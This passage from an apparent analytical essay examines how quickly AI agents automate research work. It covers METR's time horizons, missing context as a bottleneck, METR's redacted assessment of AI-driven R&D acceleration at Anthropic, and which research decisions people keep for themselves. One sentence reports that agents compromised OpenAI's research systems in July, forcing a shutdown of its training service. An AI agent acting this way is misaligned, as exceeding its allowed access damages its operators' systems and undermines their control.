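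Another is reliability, because a horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. The one-hour horizon at 50% success would fall to under a minute at 99% if METR's curve held that far. The people METR paid to do its tasks often failed too, but many failed because they lacked the expertise, got bored, or were paid in a way that rewarded giving up early and moving on. An employee who fails for those reasons can ask a colleague or try again the next day.

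The last reason is missing context. The essay examines real emails and what stopped an AI from answering them. To reply to a message about a job, the AI would have to know whether the author wanted the job. To follow up on a project, it would have to know what two people had said in an unrecorded conversation. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyone's conversations would raise serious privacy and security problems.

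The essay also calls it absurd to think that an AI able to do every one-second task could do every job, even though any job can be split into one-second pieces. Splitting a job creates new work, because each piece depends on what happened in the others, and when the result is bad it is hard to tell which piece was at fault. The idea the essay rejects is an extreme form of the free-composition view. Small models trained on chains of word problems had trouble with the dependence between pieces even when the chains were only two problems long.

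The first two of these three reasons can't explain much of the gap that Naam found for OpenAI's researchers, because their work is close to METR's in subject and Naam compared the two at the same success rate. The gap could still come from missing context, the impossible requests, and the difference in how METR and OpenAI estimate time. The essay's numbers are from 2025 and long out of date, but context has probably become more important since then, because agents are now good enough at the rest of the work that missing context is what stops them.

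### Anthropic's speed-up and the missing pages

Naam's comparison contains little about Anthropic, which has not published data of this kind, so one objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside the company from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

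The AI Futures Project based its November forecasts on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. That estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of ECI. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, in which case some of the recent rise is catching up, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

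METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, and called that judgment substantially uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half. The argument uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*progress* ∝ *labour*^0.55 × *computing power*^0.45

Doubling labour alone, which here includes work by AI, speeds up progress by 46%. Doubling computing power alone speeds it up by 37%, and doubling both doubles the speed of progress. If AI lets researchers think up and code twice as many experiments, the company has good reason to buy twice as much computing power to run them. Part of what looks like AI's contribution then comes from the extra computers. If labour and computing power always grew in step, labour would account for 55% of the effect that METR credits to AI, or 44% of the whole speed-up. This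 correction is fair, although the company might not have bought the extra computers if AI had not made them worth having.

The question matters in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for faster AI progress. The threshold is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI automation, not just more computing power, is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In August, Anthropic had said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's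 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

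*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redacted parts included an analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the most useful part for anyone asking how AI learns long tasks, because bottlenecks are the parts of the work that still have to wait for a person or for a computer to finish an experiment. The public estimate covers only progress on well-specified tasks. A company could double its pace on those and still depend on its staff for every decision about what to specify.

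### What people keep for themselves

Records like OpenAI's are good evidence of how people and agents divide the work. Agents took over much of the coding, then more of the troubleshooting and monitoring. People still chose what to study, judged whether results were worth pursuing, and decided whether to release a model. This fits the view that AI first learns what its training rewards. It also fits the results of TASTE, in which nearly all models did no better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

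But people may keep a decision for themselves for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. A company is unlikely to let an agent decide whether to release a model, even one with excellent judgment, because someone has to answer for the result. Researchers may also enjoy choosing their own questions, or may have tried an agent on the job a year ago and not tried again. In each case, the records would look the same as if the agent couldn't plan.

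The success rates alone also can't show how much of the rise came from better models, because other things changed at the same time. Between March and October, OpenAI's researchers got stronger models and better tools, learned what to ask for, and spent much more on each request. In July, after agents had compromised OpenAI's research systems, the company shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with heavy restrictions, which changed some of the work itself.

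A company could learn more by saving the requests its staff made in March, along with everything the agents could see at the time, and giving them to the newest model. This would hold the people and the requests constant. It could also assign randomly chosen tasks to agents, which would show how well agents do on tasks that people currently keep for themselves.

The interventions are probably the most informative part of the record, but OpenAI has published only how often they occur. A researcher might make up for an agent's unreliability by pointing out a mistake, give it context by explaining how a server is set up, or supply judgment by saying that a result isn't interesting enough to continue. If an engineer spent the month on the software library with an agent, a log of these interruptions would show which kind was most common. If most were facts about the code, better notes might be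 nearly enough to let the agent work alone, but they would help much less if most were choices between users who want speed and users who want nothing to change.
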